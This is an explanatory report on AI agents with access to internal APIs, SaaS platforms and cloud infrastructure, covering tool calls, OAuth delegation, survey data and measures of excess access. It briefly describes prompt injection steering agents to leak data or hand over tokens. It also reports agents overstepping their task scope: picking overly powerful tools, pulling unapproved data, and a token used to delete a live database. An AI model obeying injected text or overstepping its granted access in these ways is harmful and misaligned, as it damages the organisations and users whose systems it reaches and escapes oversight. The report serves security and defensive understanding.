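# AI agents inside production systems: access to internal APIs, SaaS platforms and cloud infrastructure, and the exposure it creates

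## What it means for an AI agent to work inside a production system

An AI agent is a program in which a language model, the kind of software behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, chooses and carries out steps by calling tools, with limited human direction. A production system is a live system that users, customers or business operations depend on, as opposed to a test or staging copy. Companies increasingly connect agents to production systems. An agent might answer a support ticket by looking up the customer's orders, correct a sales record, or restart a server that shoppers are using.

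The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), whose guidance many security teams follow, is working out how existing identity standards might apply to such agents. A paper from that work, *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026), describes agents as systems that can decide and act on their own, with limited human supervision, in pursuit of complex goals. In its design, an agent takes in instructions, fetches any further context they require, processes the results, may act, and returns a response. *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (Tallam, 2026) focuses on the action step, in which production agents modify systems of record, the databases that a company treats as the authoritative version of its customers, accounts or stock.

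### Tools and the systems behind them

A language model on its own only produces text. To do anything else, it needs tools, which are functions such as "look up an order" or "send an email" that a developer describes to the model by name, purpose and expected inputs. In a tool call, the model chooses a request and the surrounding software executes it. *The Attack and Defense Landscape of Agentic AI* (Kim, Liu and colleagues, 2026) separates retrieval tools, which collect information, from execution tools, which change something. A read can leak data and a write can damage it, so *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues, 2026) treats both as actions that need permission.

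Developers used to write separate code for each connection between an AI application and a data source. Anthropic's *Introducing the Model Context Protocol* proposed a replacement: the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard by which servers offer tools and data to AI agents. A company can put an MCP server in front of its order database once, and any compatible agent with permission can then find the available tools and call them. The Model Context Protocol (2026) release notes from July put downloads of the main software kits at close to half a billion a month. (The same machines often fetch the same library over and over, so this is a poor guide to how many agents are at work. It does show that the standard is in wide use.)

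Through such tools agents reach three broad kinds of system:

- An **internal API** is an interface through which an organisation's own programs request data or actions from one another. A billing program might fetch a customer's address through one.
- A **SaaS platform** (software as a service) is business software that an outside provider runs and customers use over the internet, such as email, customer records or ticketing. Mell and Grance (2011), in *The NIST Definition of Cloud Computing*, point out that the customer controls neither the servers nor most of the application, only some of its settings.
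- **Cloud infrastructure** is computing capacity for rent: the customer obtains processing, storage and networks from a provider and runs its own software on them. Its control plane is the part that creates, changes and deletes resources, as opposed to the data and programs inside them. Mell and Grance make self-service part of the definition of cloud computing. A customer can add a server without dealing with anyone at the provider, and so can an agent with the right permission.

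### How an agent differs from a chatbot and from a script

An AI agent with an execution tool can change records in a business system directly. A plain chatbot only returns text to the user. That text may be wrong, even harmfully so, but no record changes unless a person enters the error into the system.

A closer comparison is with the fixed scripts that companies have long run under service accounts, which are accounts for software instead of people. If a nightly script and an agent have the same password for reading and editing customer records, the database will permit both the same operations, but the two will differ in which ones they perform. The script makes the calls that its programmer wrote, so a reviewer can read the code and list nearly everything it will do with its access. An agent, as Surapani and colleagues describe it, translates goals into calls and picks among tools while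 it runs, and the outputs of earlier calls, including outputs that nobody has vetted, can influence later ones.

Kim and colleagues liken an agent's workflow to the code of a traditional program. On that analogy, part of an agent's code doesn't exist until the agent is running, and what that code does depends partly on the text the agent reads. Permissions that a script doesn't need mostly stay unused unless someone steals the password or alters the script, whereas an agent might use any of its permissions at any time.

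Kim and colleagues place systems on a scale from simple chatbots, through workflows that a developer fixes in advance, to workflows that the model determines itself. A program that uses a model to label each ticket "billing" or "technical" and then always runs the same code for that label is closer to a script than to an agent, even if its maker calls it an agent.

### Credentials, scopes and OAuth grants

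A credential is a password, key or token that a system accepts as proof of identity or permission. Its scope is the set of actions and data it permits. The simplest credential for software is an API key, a long secret string that a program sends with each request. NIST's *Back to the Future*, a blog post on agent identity, cautions that a static API key does not prove who is calling, because any person or program that has the key can use it, and that the key usually gives access to all of the API's services.

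An OAuth grant is a permission that lets one application act on an account in another without knowing its password. *The OAuth 2.0 Authorization Framework* (Hardt, 2012) describes the problems with sharing passwords instead. The outside application had to store the password and got far more access than it needed. The owner could revoke that access only by changing the password, which also cut off every other application that used it.

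Hardt gives the example of a person who wants a printing service to print photos from a photo-sharing site. She logs in to a server that the photo site trusts and approves the request there. The server then issues the printing service an access token, a string that represents a specific scope and lifetime of access. The printing service presents this token whenever it fetches photos and never receives her password. The procedure is the same when an AI agent needs access to a company mailbox. Booth and colleagues note that MCP relies on OAuth as its main method of authorising agents.

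Many of these tokens are bearer tokens. The companion standard that defines them, *The OAuth 2.0 Authorization Framework* (Jones and Hardt, 2012), specifies that anyone who has such a token can use it as any other holder can, without proving possession of a cryptographic key. As a precaution, these tokens are usually short-lived, and the sample token in the standard lasts 3,600 seconds. But the sample also comes with a refresh token, which the application can use to get new access tokens, so an agent's access can last much longer than any single token.

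### One request, step by step

Suppose that a retailer runs a support agent, and a customer writes a ticket complaining that order 48213 went through twice.

The host software, the program that runs the agent and sits between the model and everything else, collects the ticket from the ticketing platform. It sends the model, as text, the retailer's standing instructions, the ticket, and descriptions of the available tools, one of which looks up orders in the customer database. The model now has the complaint but no order data. According to *How tool use works*, part of Anthropic's developer documentation for Claude, the model receives only a tool's description and, later, its result, not the code behind it.

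The model then proposes a call by outputting a small structured block with the tool's name and the arguments, here the order number. Nothing has happened in the database yet. Surapani and colleagues stress that a model's decision to call a tool does not authorise the call, and that the surrounding system must still decide whether to allow it.

Next the host software takes the arguments out of the block, builds an ordinary web request and attaches a credential. If the credential is a bearer token, the software adds one line to the request containing the word "Bearer" followed by the token. The retailer arranged the token beforehand, and the model normally never has it. But keeping it from the model depends on careful engineering. NIST warns that keys and tokens are often left unprotected in configuration files and logs, where an agent with permission to read files could find them.

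The request reaches the customer database's API, which checks the token. Under Jones and Hardt's rules, the API refuses an expired or revoked token with error code 401, and a token whose scope is too narrow with a 403. If the token passes, the API returns the order. Tallam reduces this kind of check to one question: may this principal (the person or program that the credential represents) perform this action on this resource? The check does not consider the purpose of the request. At the moment of decision, the information is distributed as follows:

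| | Ticket text | Tool call and arguments | Credential | Order record |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model | Yes | Yes | Normally no | Not yet |
| Host software | Yes | Yes | Yes | Not yet |
| API | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Only the host software has both the ticket and the credential, and ordinary host code passes the ticket along without interpreting it. The API receives a valid credential and an order number, but not the reason for the call.

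Different situations can therefore produce the same request. The model may have read the ticket correctly, or it may have mixed up two customers' order numbers. The ticket may have contained a planted instruction to fetch somebody else's order. Or a thief may have copied the token and be calling from another machine, in which case the network address will probably differ but the token will still work. Ordinary scopes cannot be used to distinguish these cases because, as Surapani and colleagues observe, a scope such as permission to send email contains no information about the task, the recipient or the person who asked.

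Routing the call through the Model Context Protocol (MCP) does not by itself supply the missing reason. The sample call in the MCP release notes, a search for "otters", includes the tool's name, the search term, and the name and version of the calling program, but has no field for the reason for the search. This is partly deliberate, because the MCP architecture documentation makes it a design principle that servers should not be able to read the whole conversation, which stays with the host. This keeps a customer's complaint from spreading to every connected service, but it also withholds the context those services would need to judge a request. In February 2026, Booth and colleagues requested public comment on questions that included how an agent might convey the intent behind its actions.

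Finally, the host software adds the returned order record to the conversation and sends it all back to the model, which now has customer data for the first time. The model may write a reply to the customer or propose another call, such as a refund, and the cycle repeats until it stops proposing calls. The API checks each call separately and has no information about what happens to the data it releases. Tallam considers this a structural weakness of conventional access checks, because reading a confidential record and sending a message outside the company may each be allowed even when together they leak data. The model also reads any other text in the record, including anything odd a customer once typed into the delivery notes.

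### Exposure, incidents and three routes to harm

The retailer took on exposure as soon as it connected the agent, before the first ticket arrived. Exposure here means the possibility of unauthorised disclosure, change or destruction of data or systems. NIST's glossary entry *Exposure* is broader and covers the extent to which an organisation is subject to any risk. The exposure an agent creates depends largely on its reach, which is everything its usable credentials together allow it to read or change.

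The NIST glossary defines an incident as an occurrence that actually or potentially jeopardizes the confidentiality, integrity or availability of a system or its information, or that violates security policy. A token with deletion rights that sits safely inside the host software is exposure. If the token appears in a public log, that disclosure is already an incident, even if nobody has used the token, because potential jeopardy is enough. A count of agents with excessive permissions therefore measures exposure, not how many of those agents have leaked or destroyed anything.

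Exposure turns into harm by three main routes:

- The agent errs, misreading its task or choosing a bad way to carry it out, and discloses, changes or deletes something that it should have left alone.
- Hostile content steers the agent, so that it uses its legitimate access for whoever wrote the content.
- Someone steals the agent's access and uses the credential directly, without needing the agent at all.

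The routes can also join up, as when hostile content leads an agent to hand over a token.

Attackers steer agents through prompt injection. They hide instructions in content that an agent reads, and the agent then follows them, sometimes even sending out private data. Kim and colleagues call the injection indirect when the attacker plants the instructions in a web page or document that the agent later retrieves, and direct when the attacker puts them in the user's own input.

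Under the principle of least privilege, an actor should hold only the permissions its task requires. NIST's glossary entry *least privilege* extends this to processes acting on behalf of users, which includes agents. For the retailer, it might mean a token that can read orders but not delete them. However, Booth and colleagues list as an open question how to set the minimum permissions for an agent whose actions are hard to predict.

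## Which production systems agents reach

Organisations most often connect agents to their own internal applications and APIs, according to a survey that the Cloud Security Alliance (CSA), a not-for-profit industry body, ran online in January 2026. Baron (2026) reports the answers of 228 IT and security professionals, who could choose several systems from a list. The shares whose agents interact with each are:

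- Internal applications or APIs: 56%
- SaaS applications: 49%
- Cloud infrastructure: 44%
- Data platforms, such as the warehouses in which companies collect data for analysis: 37%
- Development pipelines, the automated steps that test new code and release it: 35%
- Endpoints, such as employees' laptops: 34%

These shares add up to 255%. Since 15% of respondents reported no agents in production, the other 85% connect their agents to about three of the six kinds of system on average. The retailer's support agent alone needs two, the ticketing platform and the API in front of the customer database.

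Task automation is the most common type of agent, in use at 67% of organisations. About half use agents for research or data retrieval (52%), writing code or assisting developers (50%), and security or monitoring (50%), while 41% use them for infrastructure or IT operations. In the list of systems, 34% of organisations reported agents on endpoints, which is fewer than one would expect when half have coding agents and many of those run on developers' own machines. Respondents may have thought of the laptop as where the agent runs, not as a system it reaches.

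The figures show how many organisations have agents with access to each type of system, not how much access those agents have. A company with one agent that reads a shared calendar counts the same in the SaaS figure as a company with hundreds of agents that edit sales records. The list also does not distinguish between reading from a system and changing it.

The answers are also slightly inconsistent. While 18% of respondents reported no use of agents at all, only 15% reported no agents in production. The second figure should be at least as large as the first, because an organisation without agents can't have one in production. The gap is only about seven people, who may have read the two questions differently, but it suggests that differences of two or three points are too small to rely on, including those that determine the order of the last three systems on the list. Even a random sample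 of 228 would have a margin of error of about six points either way on the larger figures.

Aembit, which sells access management for agents, paid for the survey and wrote the questionnaire with CSA's analysts, who interpreted the results. Aembit benefits if agents look widespread, so the figures are worth comparing with other counts.

### Why other counts differ

Other surveys give very different numbers for similar questions. Pogorelec (2026), in *AI agent API security hasn't caught up with agents already running*, reports that a quarter of companies run agents on APIs, less than half of CSA's 56%. (CSA's category also includes internal applications, which may account for some of the gap.)

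A Palo Alto Networks survey, covered in Help Net Security's *40% of organizations struggle to retrace AI agents' actions* (2026), found that 99% of organisations use agents for "autonomous or semiautonomous actions" in their development pipelines, compared with 35% in CSA's survey. Use of agents grew during 2026, but probably not by enough to explain the gap. "Semiautonomous" is a loose term, so some respondents may have applied it to coding assistants that only propose changes for a developer to accept.

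Security companies can avoid problems of wording by inspecting their customers' systems, but the results depend on where they look, as their counts of MCP servers show. Wiz's *State of AI in the Cloud 2026* (2026) puts adoption at 80% of organisations. Salt Labs found MCP-related infrastructure in 22% of its customers' environments in August 2026, up from 16.7% in January, according to ITPro's *AI agents have a mind of their own*. Snyk, which looks mainly at code repositories, found MCP servers in 742 of 3,044 customer accounts (24%), according to Virtualization Review's *Snyk Finds Agentic AI Stacks Outgrowing Model Inventories* (2026).

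MCP servers leave traces in several places, and each detection method checks only some of them. *Detecting Shadow AI* (2026) describes a detector that reads configuration files in an employee's user profile, so it misses any server that a developer has declared inside a single project. A scan of code repositories would generally find those servers but miss the ones configured in user profiles.

Agents inside SaaS platforms may be the easiest to overlook. An employee can build one in a project tracker or a sales system without installing anything on a company device, so software that monitors laptops won't detect it. The security company Nudge Security analysed data from its customers' systems and found that, among organisations with any agents, the median had seven and more than half ran them on at least two platforms (Help Net Security, *AI agents inherit employee access, and nobody's watching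 how they use it*, 2026). If the security staff who answered CSA's survey didn't know about agents like these, the 49% for SaaS is too low.

Agents therefore very likely reach all six kinds of system at a substantial share of organisations. The exact shares, and even the ranking of the six, are much less certain.

### The shift from reading to changing

Stein (2026), in *How are AI agents used?*, examined the balance between reading and changing through the tools that developers publish. Stein collected public MCP servers from the code-sharing site GitHub and from Smithery, a registry of such servers, then used a language model to help discard entries that were really documentation or unrelated code. Of 73,338 candidates, 19,388 servers remained. They offered 177,436 tools, which the model sorted into three classes:

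- **Perception tools** read data, for example from an internal database or a web search.
- **Reasoning tools** analyse or plan, as a calculator or a simulation does.
- **Action tools** change something outside the agent, for example by editing a file, sending an email or transferring money.

Fourteen human experts each labelled 100 tools as a check and agreed with the model's choice of class 81% of the time.

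To estimate usage, Stein matched 3,854 of the servers to monthly download counts. Between November 2024 and February 2026, action tools rose from 27% to 65% of downloads, although they make up only 36% of published tools. Most of the increase came from general-purpose tools that operate a web browser or a whole computer. These tools are hard to assign to a particular system, because an agent with a browser tool and a logged-in session can act in whatever that session opens, such as the company's email or its cloud console.

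Software development accounts for 67% of the tools in the data and 90% of server downloads. Business management, finance and customer service together account for 18% of the tools but only about 5% of server downloads. Some riskier uses are growing from a small base. For example, the number of public servers that can make payments rose from 47 in January 2025 to 1,578 in February 2026.

However, a download shows only that someone installed a server, not how often they used it. Stein also had to credit each download to every tool on the server, so a developer who installs a server for its search function adds just as much to the count for its delete function. Remote servers often need no download, and neither do the ready-made connectors in chat products. Stein warns that the figures might mostly show which tools developers are trying out, rather than which ones run in routine production.

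Stein could collect only public MCP servers, so the data include no private tools. A company that writes a server for its own order database has little reason to publish it. The data are therefore thinnest for internal applications and APIs, the most common category in CSA's survey. The 90% share for software development is probably too high for agents overall, because a GitHub tool that millions of people can use is more likely to be published than a tool for one retailer's order database.

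Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) sampled 998,481 tool calls from the company's public API and used Claude to classify them. Software engineering accounted for nearly 50% of the calls, while customer service, sales, finance and other business fields each made up no more than a few percent. The software engineering figure overstates coding agents' share of deployments, because a coding agent makes many calls in a row, such as one for each edit to a file.

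Only 0.8% of the sampled calls, or about 8,000, appeared to be irreversible. Anthropic gives the example of an email to a customer. The riskier groups of calls included retrieving patients' medical records and deploying bug fixes to production web applications, although Anthropic could not tell which calls were simulations. The sample covers a single provider and ends in early 2026, and coding agents have spread since. In a later analysis of its coding agent, Claude Code, Anthropic reported that the share of GitHub projects with coding-agent activity had more than doubled since late 2025.

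### What deployed agents do with their access

In *Measuring Agents in Production*, Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues (2025) asked people who build agents what the agents are for, which tool counts don't show. Between April and November 2025, they surveyed 306 practitioners, narrowed the responses to 86 systems in production or pilot use, and interviewed 20 teams. The leading fields were technology (48%), finance and banking (44%) and corporate services (42%), and a system could belong to more than one.

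The jobs are mostly routine office work. One agent prepares insurance approvals for clinicians. It always looks up the patient's coverage first, then reviews whether the treatment is medically necessary, then identifies risks. Another helps sales staff with customer care, and a third helps engineers work out why a service has failed. About half of the deployed agents (52%) serve the company's own employees, partly because mistakes do less harm there and someone is there to correct them.

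In this study, agents could read a lot but had limited freedom to act. About 90% of the systems read from databases and 69% retrieved confidential or sensitive data, though fewer than 30 teams answered that question. 68% of agents took at most ten steps before a person intervened. Six of the interviewed teams gave their agents read-only access. The agent that investigates failures, for instance, writes a bug report and proposes a plan, and a human engineer decides whether to carry it out.

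This seems to conflict with Stein's finding that most downloads are of action tools, but the two studies largely concern different agents. A coding agent has to edit files to be of much use, whereas an agent that prepares insurance paperwork can do most of its job by reading. Pan and colleagues also recruited largely through their professional networks and describe their sample as the leading edge of practice, not a cross-section.

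More recent surveys suggest that many companies now give agents greater freedom. Help Net Security reports that nearly three-quarters of organisations in the Palo Alto Networks survey let agents modify code, pipeline settings or production environments. *The share of enterprises trusting AI agents to make production changes* (Plumb, 2026) covers an August 2026 survey by the news site VentureBeat. Among respondents whose organisations deploy autonomous agents, 56% either already let some changes go live without human review, based on automated tests alone, or are preparing to within a year.

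VentureBeat's July figure was 75%. The drop to 56% a month later probably has more to do with who answered than with a sudden change of policy. Both figures mix current practice with plans, so 56% is not the share of companies where agents already change production unsupervised. Still, the read-only designs of 2025 are clearly not the rule everywhere.

### Sensitive data within reach

Read access alone can cause serious harm if the data are sensitive. In a survey of 1,000 full-time employees at US firms with at least 250 staff, 71% reported that agents have access to sensitive data such as customer information, intellectual property and HR records (Atwell, 2026, *1Password's research finds AI agent adoption is outpacing governance*). Half of those surveyed work in IT or security and half are developers or engineers. They answered online between 26 May and 3 June 2026.

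That is close to the 69% from Pan and colleagues, but they asked what deployed agents retrieve, while 1Password asked what agents can access, whether or not they use it. Some of 1Password's respondents may also have been thinking of agents still in development, since only 46% of the developers run agents in production, according to Help Net Security's *Your AI agents can reach data no one approved*.

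At 41% of organisations, agents access data that nobody approved for them. Atwell quotes an IT operations executive whose agent had overly broad permissions and, without any attacker involved, pulled data from the wrong system. The resulting reports were inaccurate, and the company took a while to find out why.

Atwell adds that agents access roughly twice as much data as their companies have approved. The underlying chart compares the types of data, such as HR data or regulated data, that agents are allowed to access with the types they can access in practice. The doubling therefore seems to reflect how often respondents named each type. It does not measure how many files or records agents opened.

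All of these figures are employees' impressions, and 1Password, like Aembit, sells products that control access. A third of the IT and security respondents had no idea how many agents and other non-human accounts their company uses, so they are unlikely to know precisely what data those agents reach. 1Password itself accepts that nobody can offer more than a best guess. The survey is decent evidence that access to sensitive data is common and often goes beyond what companies intended, but weak evidence for any exact percentage.

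### What one action could do at each system

Help Net Security's *AI agents keep access to company data after their work is done* (2026), which covers a survey by the security company Delinea, lists customer records, employee information, financial data, security logs and source code as data that agents can access. What an agent could do with this data depends on the system that holds it.

A system's popularity is a poor guide to the exposure it creates. Development pipelines and endpoints come last in CSA's list, yet both can give access to the other systems. A pipeline needs permission to release software into production. An endpoint such as a laptop often holds saved passwords and logged-in sessions, and *Detecting Shadow AI* quotes documentation warning that a local MCP server runs with the user's account permissions.

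Agents on laptops are also becoming more common. Cyberhaven's *2026 AI Adoption and Risk Report* (2026) tracks activity at the security company's corporate customers, where the combined number of people using the desktop versions of Claude, ChatGPT and Microsoft Copilot rose 43% between January and June 2026. These programs can read local files and carry out actions on the laptop.

The worst outcome of a single tool call differs from system to system, assuming that the agent's credential permits the action and nothing blocks it:

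| System | Typical agent tasks | Data held | Worst single action possible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Internal applications and APIs | Look up an order, correct a customer record, issue a refund | Customer, employee and payment records | Overwrite every customer's record in one bulk update |
| SaaS platforms | Sort email, answer tickets, update sales records | Messages, shared files, contacts | Share a whole drive of confidential files with an outsider |
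| Cloud infrastructure | Diagnose a failure, restart a server, add capacity | Live databases, backups, security logs | Delete a live database together with its backups |
| Data platforms | Answer questions about sales, prepare reports | Records combined from many other systems | Export the combined customer data to an outside address |
| Development pipelines | Run tests, repair a failed build, release an update | Source code, credentials for releasing software | Release malicious code to every customer at once |
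| Endpoints | Edit code, organise files, operate a browser | Local files, saved passwords, logged-in sessions | Send the user's saved passwords to an attacker, who can then enter other systems |

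## Whose authority an agent uses, and how much of it

What an agent can do in a system depends on its credential, and every credential belongs to some identity. If the retailer's support agent logs in as the head of customer service, it can do whatever she can do, but the same model working on the same ticket can only read orders if its account allows nothing else.

### The identities an agent can act under

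An agent can use a person's account, a shared service account, a workload identity (an identity for running software) or an identity of its own. The last column below gives the share of organisations in the CSA survey that use each one, as Baron reports. Respondents could choose several.

| Identity | What the receiving system can tell | Permissions that come with it | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| A person's account | The employee's name, as if she had made the request herself | Everything she may do, or the part that her token covers | 31% |
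| A shared service account | The account's name, but not which program is calling | Everything that any program on the account needs | 43% |
| A workload identity | Which software is calling, but not for whom | Whatever an administrator assigns to that software | 52% |
| An identity of its own | Which agent is calling | Whatever an administrator assigns to that agent | 36% |

An agent acts under a person's account when it uses that person's password, token or logged-in browser session. The browser session is the hardest to control. In *Identity Management for Agentic AI*, a white paper for the OpenID Foundation standards body, South (2025) warns that agents operating a browser bypass the controls that companies build into their APIs, and that their actions are nearly impossible to tell from the user's.

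Shared accounts collect permissions over time. Suppose a retailer has one script that issues refunds and another that updates addresses, both under an account called "support-automation". If the retailer then has its agent use the same account to look up orders, the agent can also issue refunds and change addresses.

With a workload identity, the platform that runs a program checks the program's identity and issues it a short-lived credential, which is replaced automatically. Nobody has to store a permanent key that a thief could copy. But as Surapani and colleagues point out, this identifies only the running software, and the receiving service also needs information about which user and task the software is working for. If one program runs the support agent for 300 employees, all their requests arrive under the same identity.

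A company can also register the agent separately, much as it would a new employee, with a named owner and its own permissions. South reports that Microsoft, Okta and others are rolling out products for this. Registration makes it possible to limit the agent's access, but a busy administrator can still give it the permissions of a whole department.

The four shares add up to 162%, and another 12% of respondents were unsure, so the rest chose nearly two identities each on average. Like the survey's other figures, these count organisations, not agents.

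### Impersonation and delegation

When an agent works for a particular person, its token can name only that person or both the person and the agent. *OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange*, the standard for swapping one token for another, calls the first impersonation and the second delegation. Under impersonation, the receiving system cannot distinguish the agent from the user, whereas under delegation the agent keeps a separate identity and the token records that it is acting for the user.

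Suppose that Dana, who works in customer support, asks the agent to look up an order. The host software sends the server that issues tokens one token representing Dana and another representing the agent. The server returns a new token, whose contents might include:

```
{
  "aud": "https://orders.retailer.example",
  "scope": "orders.read",
  "sub": "dana@retailer.example",
  "act": { "sub": "support-agent" }
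}
```

The "aud" (audience) line limits the token to the order API, and "scope" limits it to reading. The "sub" (subject) is Dana, whose authority the agent is using, and "act" (actor) identifies the agent. Without the "act" line, this would be an impersonation token. The order API could not distinguish the agent's requests from Dana's own, and both would look the same in its logs.

If the support agent passes the job to a second agent, the next token names the second agent as the actor and places the support agent inside that entry as a record of the earlier step. Under the standard, the API may base its decision only on the token's main contents and the current actor, so it can't refuse a request on the grounds that an untrusted agent handled it two steps earlier.

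Delegation lets the API apply different rules to Dana and to an agent working for Dana, but it does not in itself reduce what the agent can do. The token above would permit the same reads without its "act" line, and the server could have added permission to delete orders with or without that line. Jones and colleagues note that impersonation can also be limited in scope, in time or to a single use.

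The "act" claim (a claim is one entry in a token) has been available since 2020, but South finds that services still often cannot tell an agent's actions from its user's. The reason may be partly technical. In the draft proposal *OAuth Actor Profile for Delegation*, McGuinness (2026) points out that existing standards do not define a consistent way to represent the actor across token types. An API that relies on another company's tokens may therefore not find the agent's name where it expects it.

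### How companies set an agent's permissions

Respondents to the CSA survey also reported how their organisations typically determine an agent's access. The most common answer was preset rules or automation logic (25%), followed by the permissions of the person making the request (23%). Only 18% rely on the agent's own permissions, 11% rely on a shared account, 4% do not explicitly limit access, and 16% were unsure.

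The 18% is half the share of organisations that give agents their own identities. The two figures aren't strictly comparable, because respondents could choose several identities but apparently only one way of determining access. A company might have a few registered agents and many others that run on shared accounts. It might also give an agent its own identity and then copy an employee's permissions to it.

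About half of organisations (52%) said that agents inherit access originally meant for a person or another system, with 19% saying often and 33% sometimes. A further 29% said rarely or never, and 19% didn't know. Half of the respondents estimated that setting up and maintaining authentication for a typical agent takes a day or more, and Baron suggests that shared accounts and inherited permissions may be a practical shortcut.

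In one survey, 74% of respondents agreed that AI agents often receive more access than they need, but only 21% agreed strongly. These are opinions about agents in general, and respondents didn't have to check any agent's permissions before answering. In the same survey, 57% were at least moderately confident that agents have clearly defined identities and appropriately scoped access. If both questions went to everyone, at least 31% of respondents must have given both answers. They may have believed their own agents were better controlled than other people's, or they may have chosen "moderately confident" without having much confidence.

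Permission counts suggest that excess access is normal, and not only for agents. *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* (Parkinson, Wang and Mustafa, 2026) cites one vendor's analysis in which identities across several clouds used only 1% of their permissions. It also cites a study of 447,000 automated workflows on GitHub, 99.8% of which had more privileges than they needed. Agents often run on existing identities like these, so the 74% who see excess access are probably right.

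### Reach, need and excess

Excess access can be defined precisely. A permission pairs an operation with a resource, such as "read ticket 7", and P(c) is the set of all pairs that credential c allows. An agent with usable credentials c₁ to cₙ then has the reach

R = P(c₁) ∪ P(c₂) ∪ … ∪ P(cₙ)

where ∪ means that R includes every pair from any of the sets. The need, N, is the set of pairs that the current task requires. The excess is R − N, the pairs in R that are not in N. Perfect least privilege would mean an excess of zero.

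Suppose the support agent has one token that can read all 40,000 tickets in the ticketing platform and another that can read all 200,000 customer records. To deal with the duplicate order, it needs one ticket and one customer record:

- Reach: 40,000 + 200,000 = 240,000
- Need: 1 + 1 = 2
- Excess: 240,000 − 2 = 239,998

If both tokens also permit editing, the reach doubles to 480,000. The need rises only to three, because the agent has to write a reply on the ticket. The excess is therefore 479,997.

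An agent's excess access is better measured against its current task than against everything it might eventually need, because a mistake or a planted instruction takes effect at a given moment. The retailer could reasonably object that any customer might send the next ticket, so over a few years the agent might need nearly all 240,000 items and have little excess. But if it handles 500 tickets a day, each from a different customer, it needs only 1,000 items on any given day and only two at any given moment. *SkillScope* (2026), which examines reusable packages of instructions and code for agents, also measures excess by task, so the same action can be legitimate under one task and excessive under another.

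*Empirical Evaluation of Task-Based Permission Scoping Architecture for AI Agents* (Noyan, 2026) estimates how far a whole role's access exceeds what one task needs. The test used 600 invented tasks at an invented company with six departments. Each of 15 permissions, such as reading the database or sending external email, was weighted from 1 to 3 for risk. Limiting agents to their department's permissions removed 27.9% of the weighted exposure created by granting all 15. The reduction rose to 84.4% when a classifier also predicted from the task description which permissions were necessary and the system withheld the rest.

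That leaves 72.1% of the exposure under department limits and 15.6% under task limits, so a role's access was more than four times what the classifier allowed for a task. The real gap is probably somewhat smaller, because the classifier withheld a necessary permission in about a fifth of the test tasks. The permissions were also coarse. "Read the database" counts once whether it covers one record or 200,000, so granting it for a single task would not reduce the retailer's excess of customer records.

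Parkinson and colleagues describe a real case that resembles the retailer's. A developer connects a coding assistant to GitHub with a common type of token. The assistant can then use about 40 tools, 16 of which can write, in every repository (a project's store of code) that the developer can access. To summarise the open issues in one repository, it needs two read-only tools in that repository. If the developer had access to 50 repositories, the assistant could use about 2,000 combinations of tool and repository but would need only two for this task. GitHub offers narrower tokens, but the developer's next task might be to fix a failing build, which requires writing code, and the one after that might involve another repository. With a broad token, the developer doesn't have to change permissions each time.

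In the formula, R should include what an agent can do indirectly. *Security Risks in Tool-Enabled AI Agents* (Goel, 2026) describes an agent that runs in a restricted environment but can start a release pipeline that has production credentials. The agent never holds those credentials, but it can cause the pipeline to use them. Usable credentials also include any that an agent finds while working, such as the token used to delete a live database at the software company PocketOS.

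A simple count also gives reading a ticket the same weight as deleting a customer. *Ajar* (2026), a method for testing agent defences, weights each excess call by the harm it could do. Parkinson and colleagues suggest weights of 1 for reading, 3 for writing and 9 for administering. With these weights, unneeded permission to edit makes up three-quarters of the retailer's weighted excess. The weights ignore confidentiality, though, so reading a medical file counts the same as reading a complaint about a late parcel.

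Finally, the need depends on how the agent does the task. The support agent could look up order 48213 directly, or it could download every order from that day and search for duplicates. Under the second plan, thousands of orders would count as needed, so the calculated excess would shrink even though the agent reads far more data. Zhou and Zhang (2026) therefore argue in *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* that least privilege begins with the choice of plan. N should be the need of the least intrusive plan that does the job well enough.

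Agents don't reliably limit themselves to the access a task needs. Parkinson and colleagues cite a test of 11 models in 544 scenarios, in which six of the models chose a more powerful tool than necessary in over 30% of cases. In a much smaller test, Goel gave an agent both simple file tools and the ability to run any command on the machine. The agent went beyond the scope of its task in four of ten runs, although the file tools would have been enough.

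### How separate approvals add up

An agent's reach often grows through a series of reasonable decisions. In January, the retailer's support manager lets the agent read tickets and reply to them. In April, the owner of the customer database lets it read customer records so it can check orders. In August, the IT department lets it send email so it can ask couriers about lost parcels. The agent can now email any of 200,000 customer records to anyone, which nobody approved because each decision considered only one system.

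Kurtz and Krawiecka (2026) warn in *Who Governs the Machine?* that an agent can also accumulate access from step to step while it runs, possibly without anyone reviewing that access in between.

The number of routes by which an agent could carry data from one system to another grows faster than the number of systems. An agent that can read from and write to n systems has n × (n − 1) such routes, so three systems give six routes and six systems give 30. Adding the sixth system creates ten new routes, but the person who approves it sees a request for one connection.

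A single token can have a similar problem. Under the token exchange standard, a request for several scopes at several services is a request for every scope at every service. A program that requests one token to read customer records and write to tickets is therefore also requesting permission to write to customer records and read tickets.

Limits on amounts can fail in the same way. Zhou and Zhang give the example of an agent with permission to buy one item, which passes the job to two purchasing agents and allows each to buy one. Each stays within its limit, but the company ends up with two items.

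An agent with read-only access can still combine what it reads. Surapani and colleagues observe that an agent with access to records, tickets, messages and code changes could infer commercially sensitive facts that no single source contains. Withdrawing a permission afterwards doesn't prevent this, because the text is already in the agent's working context. Parkinson and colleagues therefore propose a system that keeps treating an agent as exposed to sensitive data until that context is gone.

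### The confused deputy

An agent may also have permissions that its user lacks, and the user can exploit them without any hacking. This problem predates language models. *The Confused Deputy* (Hardy, 1988) tells what Hardy calls a nearly true story about Tymshare, a company that rented out computer time. Its users shared a compiler, a program that turns source code into something a computer can run, and could name a file to receive debugging output. The compiler also collected usage statistics in its own directory, so Tymshare had given it permission to write to any file there.

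The company's billing records were in the same directory. One user learned the billing file's name and gave it as the destination for the debugging output. The operating system checked whether the compiler could write to that file, found that it could, and let it overwrite the bills.

Hardy argues that the compiler had authority from both the user who ran it and the company that installed it, but no way to specify which authority it was using for a particular write. The code was correct until Tymshare added the extra permission. Having the compiler check for the billing file's name wouldn't have solved the problem, because the directory held other sensitive files and some users might have had good reason to write to that directory.

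Tymshare added a command that let a program choose between its two authorities, but some applications soon needed more than two. Hardy preferred a different solution, the capability, a reference that both identifies a file and grants permission to use it. The user would give the compiler a capability for her output file, but she couldn't give it one for the billing file because she would never have had one.

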